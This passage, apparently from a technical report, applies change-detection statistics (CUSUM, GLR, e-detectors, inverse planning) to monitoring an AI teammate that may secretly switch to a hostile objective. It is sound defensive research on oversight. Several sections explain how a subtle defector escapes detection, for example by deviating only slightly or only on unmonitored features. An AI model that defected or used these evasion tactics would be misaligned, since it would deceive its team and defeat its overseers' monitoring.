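In the running example, $D(f_0\|f_1)$ is about 0.226. For $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the first formula gives $b \approx 5.45$ and the second gives a delay of about 14 steps, compared with 22 from Lorden's law.

A threshold of 5.45 has a mean time to false alarm of about 2,000 steps, not the 1,000 steps the formulas give. The formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which $W_n$ jumps past the threshold, and here a single unexpected action adds 1.39 to $W_n$. Overshoot lengthens both the time to a false alarm and the delay, so the two errors largely cancel when we use the formulas together. For $\gamma = 2{,}000$, the formulas give a delay of 16.5 steps and Lorden's law gives 24. The exact delay, counted Lorden's way, is about 17 steps.

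Ramtin, Nain and Towsley prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) that formulas of this kind become exact when the overshoot vanishes, which happens in their models when the post-change distribution approaches the pre-change one. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that David Siegmund's corrected formulas, which allow for overshoot, are also fairly accurate for small changes.

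In the running example, CUSUM's delay is about 8 steps shorter than Lorden's law gives, so the law is not a lower bound at moderate $\gamma$. About 5 of these steps come from the threshold. False alarms take roughly $1/0.226 \approx 4.4$ times as long to arrive as the guaranteed $e^b$, so the observer can set the threshold about 1.5 below $\log\gamma$. The other 3 come from the reset, which prevents a run of expected actions just after the defection from pushing the sum below zero. The savings hardly change as $\gamma$ grows, so they become a smaller share of the delay. At a $\gamma$ of one billion, the law gives 67 steps and the finer formulas give 59.

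Xie and colleagues plot the same pattern for noisy data whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.75. As $\log\gamma$ goes from 7 to 10, CUSUM's delay rises from roughly 16 to 26 steps, while the law gives 25 to 36. The slope is close to the predicted $1/D$, but the whole curve is below the law's.

### The limit when the observer has a prior

Shiryaev's version of the problem limits the probability of a false alarm, $\alpha$, instead of the mean time to one. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the corresponding limit. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the shortest possible average delay behaves like

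$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D + d}, \qquad d = -\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\log P(\nu > n)}{n}.$$

The tail rate $d$ measures how fast the prior probability that the agent is still loyal shrinks with time. For a constant switching probability $\rho$, it equals $|\log(1-\rho)|$, which is close to $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small. If the prior leaves a substantial chance of a very late change, so that $P(\nu > n)$ shrinks more slowly than exponentially, $d$ is zero and elapsed time adds nothing to the rate. The bound applies to each individual change point and to the average over the prior.

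With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the formula gives about 15 steps in the running example, which is far too low. Before the defection, the observer's posterior probability of a change is only around 0.3%, and an alarm requires it to reach 99%. The log-odds therefore have to rise by about 10.4, which takes roughly 33 steps. The formula covers only the rise from even odds to 99% and leaves out the larger rise from 0.3% to even odds.

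That omitted part depends on $\rho$ but not on $\alpha$, so it makes up a smaller share of the delay as $\alpha$ gets smaller. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee with a mean shifting from 0 to 1 and $\rho = 0.01$, the average delay was 13.9 steps at a false alarm probability of 0.56%, where the formula gives 10.2. At a false alarm probability of 5.6 in a million, the average delay was 27.6 steps, and the formula gives 23.7. The gap stayed near 4 steps while the delay roughly doubled. Lorden's law errs in the opposite direction in the running example, so neither formula is reliable enough to set a deadline for detection.

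### False alarms over a single task

A team that works on 200-step tasks cares less about $\gamma$ than about the chance of a false accusation in one task. For CUSUM, one is easy to convert into the other. Each time the sum returns to zero during a loyal run, it makes a fresh start with the same small chance of ending in a false alarm. The time to the first false alarm is therefore roughly geometric, and over $T$ steps

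$$P(\text{false alarm}) \approx 1 - e^{-T/\gamma}.$$

With $T = 200$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, this is about 18%. Reducing the risk to 1% requires $\gamma \approx 20{,}000$. The finer formulas then give a threshold of about 8.4 and a delay of about 24 steps, 10 more than with $\gamma = 1{,}000$.

*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017), a paper on monitoring satellite navigation signals, gives a bound that an observer can use to guarantee a maximum false alarm risk for CUSUM. With a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm within $T$ steps is at most $T e^{-b}$, because the sum has $T$ possible starting points and, for each of them, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches $e^b$ in a loyal run is at most $e^{-b}$. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 200 steps, the observer needs a threshold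 of 9.9, which results in a delay of about 29 steps.

Longer tasks need higher thresholds. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, fix both the chance of a false alarm over the whole task, $\delta_F$, and the chance of an overlong delay, $\delta_D$. They define the latency $\ell$ as the smallest delay that a rule reaches or exceeds with probability at most $\delta_D$, wherever the change comes. For long tasks, no rule can have a latency much below

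$$\frac{\log T + \log(1/\delta_F) + \log(1 - \delta_F - \delta_D)}{K}, \qquad K = \log \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right].$$

$K$ is always larger than $D$. In the running example, the likelihood ratio averages 2 after the defection, so $K = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. For 200 steps, a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of an overlong delay, the expression gives about 14 steps. Like Lorden's law, the expression holds only asymptotically, in this case as $T$ grows.

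The unavoidable delay grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Under the finer formulas, doubling the length while keeping the same risk adds about 2.2 steps to the delay.

Detection takes longer when the length of the task isn't known in advance. Huang and Veeravalli note that with any constant threshold, the chance of a false alarm approaches 1 as the task gets longer, and they propose a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the time elapsed. For a 1% risk of a false alarm in the running example, this threshold would reach at least 12.7 by step 200. Detecting a defection near that point would take more than 37 steps, compared with 24 for an observer who knew the task would last 200 steps.

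### When defectors are rare

Even a 1% risk of a false alarm per task can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that a teammate defects in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a company runs 10,000 tasks. Ten teammates defect, and for simplicity the detector catches all of them, although in practice it would miss some who defect near the end. The table shows how many loyal teammates the detector also accuses.

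| $\gamma$ | False alarm risk per task | Mean delay | False alarms in 10,000 tasks | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 14 steps | about 1,800 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 24 steps | about 100 | 91% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 31 steps | about 10 | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 39 steps | about 1 | 9% |

At $\gamma = 20{,}000$, an accused teammate is still ten times as likely to be loyal as to have defected. If one teammate in ten defected, the same detector would catch 1,000 defectors and accuse about 90 loyal teammates, so only about 8% of its alarms would be false.

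Moving from the first row to the last makes false alarms about 1,800 times rarer but adds only 25 steps of delay. For a defector this easy to distinguish, an observer who can wait 39 steps can have alarms that are usually correct. If the observer needs an answer within 14 steps, almost every accused teammate will be innocent, so the observer has to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

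These figures also depend on knowing $f_0$ very accurately. If loyal teammates made unexpected moves slightly more than 10% of the time, false alarms would be more common than in the table, and the error would matter most in the last row, where the detector relies on very rare sequences.

### Agents whose actions depend on the situation

So far, each action has carried the same evidence wherever the teammate is. For a real agent, the probabilities depend on the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects its choice, such as its position on a map or the contents of the file it is editing. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a loyal teammate takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_1(a \mid s)$ the probability for a defector. The evidence that a defector gives away per step in state $s$ is

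$$D_s = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s) \log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Where an action leads next depends on the environment. As long as the environment responds in the same way to both kinds of teammate, those probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The overall rate is then an average,

$$D = \sum_s \mu_1(s)\, D_s,$$

where $\mu_1(s)$ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in state $s$ after it defects.

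Veeravalli and Banerjee state Lai's theorem for observations that depend on earlier ones, so it covers this case too. If the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a constant $I$, the lower bound on delay becomes $\log\gamma / I$. The Bayesian bound changes in the same way.

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters*, use the Bayesian version for processes in which each observation depends on the one before. One of their motivating examples is a kitchen robot that must detect when its task changes, say from chopping vegetables to cutting meat. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) derives a similar upper bound on the delay, roughly the threshold divided by the average score under post-change behaviour.

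The weights $\mu_1(s)$ come from the states the agent visits after defecting, which may differ from those it visited before. A state has $D_s = 0$ if the agent takes each action with the same probability under both objectives. The thieving courier's drive to the depot consists of such states.

Suppose the objectives conflict on only one step in five in the running example. On those steps the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 as before, and on the others they are equal. $D$ then drops from 0.311 to 0.062. Loyal teammates also have fewer chances to look suspicious, so the observer can lower the threshold from 8.4 to about 6.8 and keep the per-task risk at 1%. Even so, the mean delay rises from 24 steps to about 93, nearly half of the task.

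The average of $D_s$ can also be a poor guide to the delay when the evidence is unevenly spread. If a teammate defects at the start of a 40-step stretch with $D_s = 0$, the delay is at least 40 steps whatever the threshold. At the other extreme, there may be a state where a loyal teammate takes some action with probability 0.001 and a defector takes it with probability 0.5, while both otherwise take the same expected action. In that state $D_s$ is about 2.8, as much evidence as nine ordinary steps of the running example. If a defector reaches such a state only once per task, the delay depends largely on when that happens. Lai's result assumes that the average has time to settle, which it may not in a 200-step task with only a few informative steps.

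The observer's choices can also affect $D$. *FAST* (2026) studies an observer who can monitor only some of the data sources at a time, and uses the set of sources with the largest KL divergence as its benchmark. In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the rate depends on the policy a controller follows while watching for a change in its environment. A teammate's situation depends partly on what the rest of the team does, so an observer may be able to raise $D$ by probing.

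### When the change is slight

Lorden's law applies as $\gamma$ grows with $D$ fixed. If $\gamma$ is fixed and $D$ shrinks instead, $\log\gamma/D$ grows without limit, but the true delay can't. An observer could ignore the teammate and raise the alarm at step $\gamma$. That rule has a mean time to false alarm of exactly $\gamma$, and its detection delay never exceeds $\gamma$ steps. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the law gives a longer delay than this rule whenever $D$ is below about 0.007.

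The finer formulas behave correctly. When pre-change and post-change behaviour are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so we can write $D$ for both. The first formula becomes $e^b - b - 1 \approx \gamma D$, so the threshold depends on the product $\gamma D$. While this product is large, $b$ is about $\log(\gamma D)$ and the delay is about

$$\frac{\log(\gamma D) - 1}{D}.$$

As $D$ shrinks, the threshold has to come down too, or false alarms would become rarer than the observer requires and the delay needlessly long. Once $\gamma D$ is well below 1, $b$ is small, and both $e^b - b - 1$ and $b + e^{-b} - 1$ are close to $b^2/2$. The delay is then

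$$\frac{b^2/2}{D} \approx \frac{\gamma D}{D} = \gamma,$$

and CUSUM does hardly better than the blind rule.

The next table shows both calculations for increasingly subtle defectors. In every row, the loyal teammate takes the expected action with probability 0.9, and the observer knows exactly how the defector behaves.

| Defector's probability of the expected action | $D$ | Lorden's law, $\gamma = 1{,}000$ | Finer formulas, $\gamma = 1{,}000$ | Finer formulas, $\gamma = 20{,}000$ |
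|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.311 | 22 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.80 | 0.044 | 156 steps | 62 steps | 126 steps |
| 0.85 | 0.012 | 565 steps | 143 steps | 361 steps |
| 0.89 | 0.0005 | 12,800 steps | 540 steps | 3,190 steps |

For the subtlest defector, the delay at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ is more than half of $\gamma$. Ramtin and colleagues prove that an adversary who adjusts the size of its deviation to the detector's false alarm limit can keep the delay of even the best detector on the order of $\gamma$.

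A subtle defector may also do less harm per step, which makes a long delay more tolerable if the harm builds up gradually. But with a 1% risk of a false alarm, the observer would need 361 steps on average (last column) to detect a defector who takes the expected action with probability 0.85. In a 200-step task, most such defections would therefore go unnoticed even if they began at the first step.

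## Detecting a switch to an unknown objective

The delays in the last section assume that the observer knows the defector's action probabilities. Usually the observer doesn't even know the new objective, which determines those probabilities. CUSUM, Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule all need them, because they score each action by comparing $f_1$ with $f_0$. If the observer has to guess $f_1$, the defector's actions will normally follow some other distribution, $g$.

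### When the guess is wrong

The average score per step after the change is then a difference between two divergences, as Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, show:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_g[\ell(X)] = D(g\|f_0) - D(g\|f_1).$$

The running total climbs only if the real behaviour is closer, in KL divergence, to the guess than to loyalty. Suppose the observer in the running example expects a defector to take the expected action with probability 0.6, but the real defector takes it with probability 0.8. Unexpected actions still score 1.386 and expected ones −0.405, so the drift is

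$$0.2 \times 1.386 - 0.8 \times 0.405 \approx -0.047.$$

The total tends to fall even though the defector deviates twice as often as a loyal teammate. The total's drift is negative when the real probability of the expected action exceeds about 0.774.

CUSUM can still raise an alarm, but only through a chance cluster of unexpected actions, as in a false alarm. The reasoning behind the finer formulas also covers this case. Let $r$ be the non-zero number for which $e^{r\ell(X)}$ averages 1 under $g$. The mean time to an alarm is then about

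$$\frac{e^{rb} - rb - 1}{-r\mu}.$$

A loyal teammate has $r = 1$ and a correctly guessed defector has $r = -1$. Substituting these values gives the two earlier formulas. For the defector at 0.8, $r$ is about 0.17. The table shows the mean delays for right and wrong guesses.

| $\gamma$ | Defector at 0.8, guess 0.8 | Defector at 0.8, guess 0.6 | Defector at 0.6, guess 0.6 | Defector at 0.6, guess 0.8 |
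|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 steps | 76 steps | 14 steps | 17 steps |
| 20,000 | 126 steps | 225 steps | 24 steps | 31 steps |
| 2,000,000 | 230 steps | 766 steps | 39 steps | 53 steps |

At $\gamma = 1{,}000$ the wrong guess adds little delay, because the threshold is low enough for random fluctuations to cross it. But with a negative drift, the delay eventually grows like a power of $\gamma$ (here $\gamma^{0.17}$) rather than like $\log \gamma$, so the added delay rises steeply as the observer makes false alarms rarer. At $\gamma = 20{,}000$, expecting an obvious defector and meeting a subtle one adds 99 steps, compared with 7 for the opposite mistake.

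### Searching for the best-fitting behaviour

Instead of guessing, the observer can let the record choose. Let $f_\theta$ be a family of possible post-change behaviours, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the observer doesn't know. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) rule searches over both the change point and $\theta$:

$$G_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n}\; \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \sum_{i=k}^{n} \log\frac{f_\theta(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}.$$

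In the running example, $\theta$ can be the defector's probability of an unexpected action. The best-fitting $\theta$ for any stretch of the record is the share of unexpected actions in it, provided that share is above 10%. In the earlier trace, five of the eight actions from step 8 to step 15 were unexpected, so the best fit is 0.625. This gives a total of 6.54, compared with 5.72 for the CUSUM that assumed 0.4.

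The search also fits noise. A defector who always deviates best explains a single slip, so the slip scores $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ instead of 1.39. Three slips in a row score 6.91, above CUSUM's threshold of 5.45. The GLR rule therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the same mean time to false alarm.

Lorden proved that this higher threshold matters less and less as $\gamma$ grows. For families with one unknown parameter and a standard mathematical form (the exponential families, which include yes-or-no records like this one), the delay approaches $\log\gamma/D$ for every possible $\theta$ at once. With more unknowns the approach is slower. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound for $K$ unknown parameters, under which any rule must satisfy, for some post-change behaviour in the family,

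$$D \times \text{delay} \;\ge\; \log\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\log\log\gamma + O(1).$$

At $\gamma = 20{,}000$, the first term is 9.9 and each unknown parameter adds 1.15. With $D = 0.311$, the first term contributes 32 steps of delay and each unknown parameter adds about 3.7. Ten unknown parameters therefore add 37 steps, more than the first term does.

Knowing something about the likely form of the change can recover part of this loss. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams in which a change affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100, with the same total divergence each time. Rules designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when few streams changed, but lost this advantage as more did. An observer who tracks many signals from a teammate faces the same choice of rule, since a new objective might show in one kind of action or slightly in all of them.

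### Limiting the search to recent steps

The GLR rule generally has no one-line update like CUSUM's. The best $\theta$ can change with every new action, so the observer has to keep the whole record and search it again at each step, which takes more work as the record grows. In 1976, Willsky and Jones proposed searching only the change points in the last $w$ steps. Lai generalized this method in *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems* (1998).

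The window must be long enough to gather the evidence for an alarm. Wang and Xie give the requirement as

$$w \ge \frac{\log\gamma}{D_{\min}},$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the divergence of the subtlest change that the observer wants to catch. With a window of this size, the rule keeps its asymptotic guarantee, and the work per step stops growing, although in general it is still at least proportional to $w^2$. For $\gamma = 20{,}000$, a defector at 0.6 requires a window of 32 steps. A defector at 0.8 requires 223 steps, so in a 200-step task the window would save nothing.

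Another rule estimates $\theta$ from the $w$ actions before the current one, then uses the estimate to score the current action in an ordinary CUSUM update. Wang and Xie report that this window-limited CUSUM needs a window that grows only like $\sqrt{\log\gamma}$, because roughly estimating the new behaviour takes fewer observations than confirming that a change has occurred. Leaving out the current action also preserves the false alarm guarantee. The estimate is fixed before the action arrives, so the likelihood ratio still averages 1 while the teammate is loyal. The GLR rule lacks this property because it fits $\theta$ to the same actions it scores.

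### Averaging over possible objectives

If the observer can list the objectives that a defector might adopt, and knows how an agent would act under each, the search becomes much simpler. The observer runs one CUSUM per candidate, gives candidate $\theta$ a weight $p_\theta$ (with weights that sum to 1), and raises the alarm when

$$\sum_{\theta} p_\theta\, e^{W_n^\theta} \ge e^{b}.$$

This is a mixture rule. Taking the largest term instead of the sum gives a weighted version of the GLR rule. According to Halme and Koivunen, the delays of both rules stay within a constant number of steps of the best possible delay for every candidate on the list as $\gamma$ grows.

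A long list of candidate objectives adds little delay. A candidate with weight $p_\theta$ triggers the alarm by itself once its CUSUM reaches $b + \log(1/p_\theta)$. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the extra evidence required is 6.9, which takes about 22 steps to accumulate at $D = 0.311$. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because a defector that may or may not interfere with each of 20 subsystems has about a million possible objectives.

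Even two candidates help in the running example. Suppose the observer runs one CUSUM for 0.6 and another for 0.8, each with a mean time to false alarm of 40,000 steps, so that the pair has a mean of roughly 20,000 or more. The pair detects a defector at 0.6 after about 26 steps and one at 0.8 after about 142. The best single CUSUM for each defector takes 24 and 126 steps respectively, but works well only for that defector.

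For a continuous range of behaviours, the sum becomes an integral over $\theta$, and the simple update is usually unavailable again. Xie and colleagues report that almost any choice of weights still gives the best possible delay to first order, even for dependent observations. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2018) prove a similar result for a weighted Shiryaev–Roberts rule when the limit on false alarms is instead a cap on the probability of one within any window of fixed length. This cap is closer to what a team needs for tasks of fixed length than a limit on the mean time to false alarm.

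### Preparing for the hardest defector

The lopsided errors in the first table suggest the simpler remedy of using a single CUSUM designed for the subtlest defector worth catching. Unnikrishnan and colleagues formalised this idea using the least favourable distributions, the pair of pre-change and post-change behaviours in the observer's sets that are hardest to tell apart. They proved that when such a pair exists in a suitably strong sense, its CUSUM minimises the worst delay over both sets under Lorden's criterion, for every $\gamma$, not just in the limit.

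If the observer in the running example wants to catch every defector who takes the expected action with probability 0.8 or less, the least favourable defector is the one at exactly 0.8. The rule needs no estimation and keeps CUSUM's one-line update. It is slower than necessary for everyone else, by a factor that asymptotically is at most

$$\frac{D(g\|f_0)}{D(g\|f_0) - D(g\|f_1^*)},$$

where $f_1^*$ is the least favourable defector and $f_0$ is known. For a defector at 0.6 this factor is about 1.5.

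Unnikrishnan and colleagues compared the robust rule with GLR on noisy data whose mean rose from 0 to an unknown value between 0.1 and 3, with $\gamma = 1{,}000$. The table gives the worst-case mean delays.

| New mean | CUSUM that knows the new mean | Robust CUSUM | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 117 | 184 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

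GLR takes twice as long as the robust rule to detect the smallest change, despite its asymptotic guarantee, but it detects the largest change nearly as fast as the informed rule. An observer therefore has reason to choose the robust rule if the main concern is subtle defection, and GLR or a mixture if it is rapid damage by an obvious defector.

*Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) defines the set of possible defectors by Wasserstein distance instead of a formula with a few parameters. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If loyal behaviour is known and the set is convex, the asymptotically robust rule is again a CUSUM for the least favourable member. Someone still has to choose the size of the set, and if it includes behaviour very close to loyalty, the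 rule detects every defector slowly.

### E-detectors

The observer's model of loyal behaviour may be incomplete too. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, replace the single distribution $f_0$ with a whole class of acceptable behaviours, $\mathcal{P}$. An e-detector is a non-negative running score $M_n$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[\tau]$$

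for every stopping rule $\tau$ and every loyal behaviour $P$ in the class. In other words, while the teammate is loyal, the score cannot outgrow the number of steps on average. As with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, an alarm threshold of $\gamma$ therefore guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. The guarantee holds at every $\gamma$, without independence and without any assumption about the change point, which an adversary may choose after seeing the record.

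To build an e-detector, the observer assigns each action a factor $L_n$ whose average, given everything so far, is at most 1 under every loyal behaviour. The observer then computes the score with the Shiryaev–Roberts update, using $L_n$ in place of the likelihood ratio.

In the running example, if the current chance of an unexpected action is $u$, the likelihood ratio averages $4u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-u)$, which is at most 1 exactly when $u \le 0.1$. The false alarm guarantee therefore covers any teammate whose chance of an unexpected action never exceeds 10%, even if that chance depends on earlier actions and changes from step to step.

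Evidence of a switch builds more slowly when the class of loyal behaviour is wider. To tolerate loyal teammates who deviate up to 15% of the time, the observer must lower the factors to about 2.67 and 0.71. A defector at 0.6 then produces only 0.18 of evidence per step instead of 0.31. If the post-change behaviour is unknown, the observer can still average e-detectors built for different possibilities, because the average is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues also prove near-optimal delays for some classes, but their delay analysis assumes that the actions after the change are independent of those before it.

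A test of the method used eight seasons of points differences for the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The only assumptions were that the average difference was at most −1 before the change and above 1 after it, and that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. The detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

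### Learning what loyalty looks like

Someone who monitors a factory can record thousands of normal items before the detector starts. An observer of a new teammate may have no such history, and would then have to learn $f_0$ from the same data in which the defection may occur.

Small errors in the baseline can greatly increase the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the observer assumes that loyal teammates deviate 10% of the time and sets the threshold for a mean time to false alarm of $\gamma = 20{,}000$ steps, but this teammate deviates 15% of the time while loyal. The formula for wrong guesses gives an actual mean time to false alarm of about 1,200 steps, so the risk of a false accusation in a 200-step task rises from 1% to about 15%.

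Estimating a loyal teammate's deviation rate accurately enough takes most of the task. After $n$ loyal steps, the standard error of a 10% rate is $\sqrt{0.09/n}$, so estimating it to within 5 percentage points (two standard errors) takes about 144 steps. After only 20 steps, about one loyal teammate in eight has not yet deviated. An observer who estimated the rate from that record alone would set it to zero and treat the first deviation as proof of defection.

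Waiting longer risks contaminating the baseline with steps taken after the defection. If the teammate defects at step 101 and the observer uses the first 150 steps as the baseline, the estimated loyal rate is about 20%. Against that baseline, the defector's 40% rate yields only 0.105 of evidence per step, a third of the true $D$.

One response is to extend the robust approach to loyal behaviour too. Unnikrishnan and colleagues tried this on a mean that rises from 0 to 1, allowing a small share of the observations before and after the change to come from any distribution. The robust CUSUM took 11.3 steps to detect the change when designed for 0.5% contamination and 15.1 when designed for 5%, compared with about 10.5 for a rule given both distributions. Their proof for Shiryaev's rule doesn't extend to an uncertain baseline. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity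 Sets* (2022) builds sets around estimates of both distributions, which suits an observer who has samples but no formula for either.

Some e-detectors do not need the baseline. One version that Shin and colleagues describe compares two streams and detects when they stop having the same distribution, so an observer could compare the teammate with a trusted agent on the same kind of work. Another looks for any departure from exchangeability, the property that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Most honest work does not fit that description well, because a teammate's behaviour can change while its objective stays the same, as when it first reads the files and then edits them.

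### Temporal weight redistribution

Jarboui and Perchet estimate the old and new behaviour together, and use the theory of detection delay to assign observations to each. If an ideal detector raised the alarm now, at step $n$, the change would probably have happened about $|\log\alpha|/(D+d)$ steps ago, the delay that the Bayesian limit predicts. The observer can therefore learn the new behaviour from roughly that many recent steps and the old behaviour from everything earlier.

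Jarboui and Perchet model the unknown change point with a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, whose mean lies one predicted delay before $n$ and whose standard deviation equals that delay. They split each observation between the old and new behaviour. The old behaviour's share is the probability that the change came after that observation, and the new behaviour gets the rest. In the running example, with $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the predicted delay is about 15 steps. At step 100, the probability that an action belongs to the old behaviour is about 96% for step 60, 50% for step 85 and 14% for step 100.

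At each step, the method

1. draws a random sample of past observations and adjusts the two estimates to fit their weighted shares of it;
2. scores the latest observation by its log-likelihood ratio under the two estimates;
3. adds this score to a CUSUM or Shiryaev statistic and compares the statistic with the threshold.

The predicted delay depends on $D$, so the method recalculates the delay from the current estimates as it runs. The computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the record.

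In this simple form the method has two weaknesses. Before any change, both estimates settle on the old behaviour, so the scores stay near zero instead of being negative and no longer pull the statistic down. Jarboui and Perchet therefore subtract a penalty that is large when the two estimates are nearly the same. Long after a change, new observations enter the estimate of the old behaviour until both estimates describe the new one. To prevent this, the method updates the old estimate less and less often once the two begin to diverge, and moves the dividing point further back. When Jarboui and Perchet switched these corrections off in turn, they found that the second correction was essential at high thresholds, while the penalty helped mainly at lower ones.

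The tests used ten-dimensional data from randomly generated neural networks, with $D = 0.3$, almost the same as in the running example. Each of the 500 runs had 1,000 steps, with a change halfway through. The method's false alarm rate stayed close to that of a detector given both behaviours in advance, and at high thresholds its delay approached that of GLR. A competing rule, which learned its baseline from a tenth of the pre-change record and then kept updating its estimate of the new behaviour, failed to control its false alarm rate. In another test with short pre-change records, the competing rule often raised the alarm before the change.

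These results are encouraging for short records, but the method lacks an e-detector's false alarm guarantee. Its theoretical bounds assume accurate likelihood ratios, and Jarboui and Perchet acknowledge that nothing can ensure their accuracy before the change, when no example of the new behaviour exists. The penalty and other settings also need tuning, and their best values depend on the unknown $D$.

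### Following an agent from task to task

The same paper includes an experiment that resembles watching a teammate. A simulated robot arm moves its hand to a target, and each time it succeeds it receives a new target. An observer, the "copycat", sees the arm's positions and movements for 500 steps but not the targets. It knows how an optimal arm would move for any given target, and has to notice each switch and work out the new target. (Inferring an agent's goal from its actions is the subject of the next section.)

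The log-likelihood ratio started negative, rose to around zero and became clearly positive after each switch. Once the statistic crossed the threshold, the copycat took its estimate of the new target as the new baseline and started again. The arm's occasional random moves produced brief peaks but no false alarms. The copycat's estimates of the target were more reliable than those from a simpler method that fitted the last ten observations.

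In two harder tasks, the arm had to push an object to a target, or pick it up and place it there. The arm first reaches for the object in the same way whatever the target is, so those movements carry almost no information about the target. When the arm began to handle the object, the detector registered a change although the target was the same. This error improved the copycat's estimates because the method then discarded the uninformative movements. But the same error would lead an observer looking for defection to wrongly accuse an honest teammate that had only moved from a routine phase of its task to one specific to its goal.

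Jarboui and Perchet also replaced the known optimal movements with a model learned from examples. The copycat still did better on average than the simpler method with the same learned model, but its error leveled off higher than with the known movements, because longer observation could not remove the error in the model. This problem would probably be worse for a defection detector, since the robot's targets all came from one known family and the arm never tried to hide them.

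### Changes that a single score can miss

So far, the observer in the running example has reduced each action to "expected" or "unexpected". Similarly, a monitor for a language model often reduces each response to a score, such as a safety or reliability score. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* instead starts from the whole conditional distribution of the response, given the current prompt and the history before it. That distribution can change while the overall distribution of the score stays the same.

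Suppose one step in ten, at random, involves access permissions. A loyal teammate deviates on 10% of steps of every kind. After defecting, it deviates on 55% of the permission steps and, by working more carefully, on only 5% of the others. The overall rate is still $0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 10\%$. $D$ is therefore zero for an observer who records only whether each action was expected, and longer observation will not help them detect the switch.

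An observer who also records the kind of step gets about 0.63 of evidence from each permission step and 0.017 from each other step, an average of 0.078 per step. With $\gamma = 20{,}000$, the finer formulas give a delay of about 80 steps, which is slow but fits within the task.

Lai's extension of CUSUM to dependent data, which Xie and colleagues describe, scores each observation by its conditional log-likelihood ratio,

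$$Y_i = \log\frac{f_1(X_i \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1})}{f_0(X_i \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1})},$$

and otherwise works as before. It can use any difference in how the teammate responds to its situation, but the observer now needs a model of loyal behaviour in every situation that might arise. This makes the baseline far harder to learn than a single rate of 10%. The baseline may also move, since *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points to work on multi-agent systems in which fixed baselines can fail because deployed agents learn, drift or receive inputs that adapt to them. In practice the observer has to choose a few features of the situation to condition on, and a defector whose behaviour changes only in the features left out will look loyal.

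## Inferring goals that can change during a task

To judge an action, an observer needs to know how likely a loyal teammate and a hostile one would each be to take it in that situation. Nobody can list those probabilities in advance for every situation. An observer using inverse planning calculates them from the goals the teammate might have, then looks for the goal that would make the observed actions approximately rational.

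### Inverse planning

The calculation starts with ordinary planning. For each possible goal $g$, the observer works out $Q_g(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and heading efficiently for the goal from then on. If every step has a cost, this value is the expected total cost with a minus sign. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model only makes better actions more probable:

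$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When $\beta = 0$, all actions are equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows the agent approaches a perfect planner.

The probabilities in the running example could come from such a model. Suppose the teammate chooses at each step between the expected action and one alternative, and the alternative wastes a step if the teammate is pursuing the team's goal. With $\beta = 2.2$, a loyal teammate takes the expected action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2.2}) \approx 0.9$. If the alternative is worse by only 0.18 of a step under the hostile objective, the same $\beta$ gives a probability of 0.6. A less reliable teammate's goal is harder to infer. Halving $\beta$ changes the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.55, which cuts $D$ from 0.31 to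 about 0.09.

Bayes' rule then converts action probabilities into beliefs about the goal:

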